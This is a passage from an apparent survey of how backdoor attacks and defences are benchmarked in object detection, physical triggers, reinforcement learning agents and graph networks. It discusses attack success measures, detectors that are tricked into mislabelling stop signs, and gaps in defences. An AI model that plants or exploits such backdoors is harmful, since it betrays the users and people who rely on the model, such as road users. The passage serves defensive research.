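*BackdoorVLM* compares attacks but doesn't rank defences. Neither it nor BackdoorDM comes with evidence of how many other groups have adopted it. Researchers now have a shared starting point, so the remaining gap is probably in how widely these benchmarks are used and how much they cover.

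### Object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. An attacker may want the detector to mislabel an object, miss it or detect one that isn't there. Recent papers use COCO, the older Pascal VOC and the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset. Common models are Faster R-CNN, FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO, a transformer.

These studies are hard to compare partly because ASR can mislead. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that a detector can report two labels for one object. The earlier BadDet attack had an ASR above 99% on COCO with three detectors, but the detectors still reported the true label for 45% to 76% of the triggered objects. A car that detects both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign in the same place may well stop, even though ASR counts the attack as a success.

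Dunnett and colleagues therefore also report the true detection rate, the share of triggered objects that the detector still labels correctly. With their own attack, the rate was at most 3.2% on COCO. But their attacker controls the whole training process, while BadDet's attacker only changes the data. They also found that two earlier attacks meant to make objects disappear hid fewer than half of the objects on FCOS and Faster R-CNN.

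There is less work on defences. When Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues wrote *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (May 2026), they knew of only one earlier method for repairing a backdoored detector, and it was designed for Faster R-CNN. Their January paper says this method needs only clean data, but the May paper says it needs both clean and backdoored data.

Defences for classifiers don't transfer easily to object detectors. Some search for a small change to an image that makes the model give a wrong label, then train the model to resist it. But a detector makes many predictions for each image, and the attacker may want it to miss an object rather than mislabel it. Dunnett and colleagues search for changes that cause either error, and concentrate the repair on the affected object. Only four months earlier, they had described adapting this family of defences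 as future work, so gaps in this area can close quickly. Most pruning methods still don't extend cleanly to a transformer such as DINO, because they assume the channels of a convolutional network.

Other attacks affect every object in a scene at once. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested existing defences against these attacks and found that none generalised well.

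Dunnett and colleagues have published their evaluation code, which could become a shared benchmark if other groups adopt it. For now, object detection has many studies but no shared benchmark, and the same is true of video and of segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. Abbasi and colleagues list the lack of standard benchmarks across vision tasks as an open problem.

### Physical triggers

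*FIGhost* (2025) lists stickers, traffic cones, footballs and laser spots among the physical triggers that researchers have tried, and adds fluorescent ink. An attacker can switch a laser on and off, while a sticker affects every car that passes. Most of this work targets object detectors, and little of it targets image-text models. *CIS-BA* (2025), another attack on detectors, cites a 2022 attack that uses rotation as the trigger.

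The closest thing to a shared test is the Physical Traffic Sign Dataset, which covers only traffic signs. Doan and colleagues introduced it with their own attack, and Dunnett and colleagues used it to test detectors trained on Mapillary images. For faces, *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) uses a network called DeepID and 599,967 images of 1,283 people from YouTube. It apparently blends the triggers into the training images with software, so its results may not hold for someone wearing a trigger.

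A general benchmark for physical triggers would be difficult to build. Researchers would have to recreate conditions such as rain or street lighting themselves, and two groups that print the same trigger may get different colours.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) divides backdoor attacks on these agents into two main groups. In one, the trigger is a patch in what the agent sees, much like a BadNets patch. In the other, the trigger is a particular series of moves by an opponent.

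Atari games are the closest thing to a standard test. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) uses four of them, and *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) uses those four and two others. Other choices vary widely. *BehaviorGuard* adds three contests between simulated bodies, including sumo wrestling. *PNAct* (2025) uses simulated robots that must reach a goal safely, and *UNIDOOR* (2025) compares five attacks in 13 scenarios of its own.

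The measures also depend on the task. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) tests agents trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, and transfers some of them to real robots. If the agent chooses from a list of actions, the ASR is the average probability of the attacker's action $a^+$ once the trigger $\delta$ is in the state $s$. If actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the agent's action $\pi(\delta(s))$ only has to come close:

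$$\text{ASR} = \text{share of states } s \text{ for which } \left\| a^+ - \pi(\delta(s)) \right\|_\infty \leq 0.2.$$

A clean agent can meet this condition by accident. If it has one control and spreads its actions evenly between −1 and 1, up to 20% of them will fall within 0.2 of the target. Accidental matches are rarer with several controls, so an ASR of 20% that could arise by chance in one environment can be good evidence of a working attack in another.

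Results can also vary greatly between episodes. In one *PNAct* test, a baseline agent had an average safety cost of 87.91 with a standard deviation of 163.79, so a few episodes could determine which method looks safer. The field seems to have no shared benchmark for backdoors, although several groups use the same games and the same older attack, TrojDRL.

### Graphs

Graph networks learn from data about connections, such as which papers cite each other or which atoms in a molecule share a bond. They may classify single nodes or whole graphs. The trigger is usually a small group of extra nodes or edges. Common datasets include the citation networks Cora and PubMed. Common models include graph convolutional networks and graph attention networks, which weight a node's neighbours by their relevance.

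Researchers keep publishing backdoor attacks and defences for graph models, including *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) and *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026). The latter cites the Open Graph Benchmark, a general collection of graph datasets without backdoors. No shared set of graph backdoor attacks and defences seems to exist. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) targets large pretrained graph models, so any new benchmark would have to cover these as well as earlier graph models.

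### One general suite or several specialised ones?

Abad and colleagues want defences that work on any type of data, but concede that specialised defences are often more reliable in industry. The same argument applies to tests. A car maker needs to know whether its detector still sees stop signs, which it can't learn from an average over images, text and sound. The true detection rate, which is essential for a detector, has no obvious meaning for a chatbot.

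Backdoor studies in vertical federated learning already all used CIFAR-10, but results on it did little to predict results on other datasets. For example, an attack that Zhao and colleagues call BadVFL* had a success rate of 57% on CIFAR-10, 7% on KUHAR and 99% on NUSWIDE.

Specialised tests have drawbacks too. A small field has fewer people to find mistakes in shared code, and the people who write the benchmark may have a method to promote, as with *BadDet+*. A general suite can expose unnoticed assumptions, such as fine-pruning's reliance on a type of layer that BERT lacks.

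The specialised test is probably the better guide for someone choosing a defence for a particular product. Researchers who claim that a defence works in general still need tests on several types of data.
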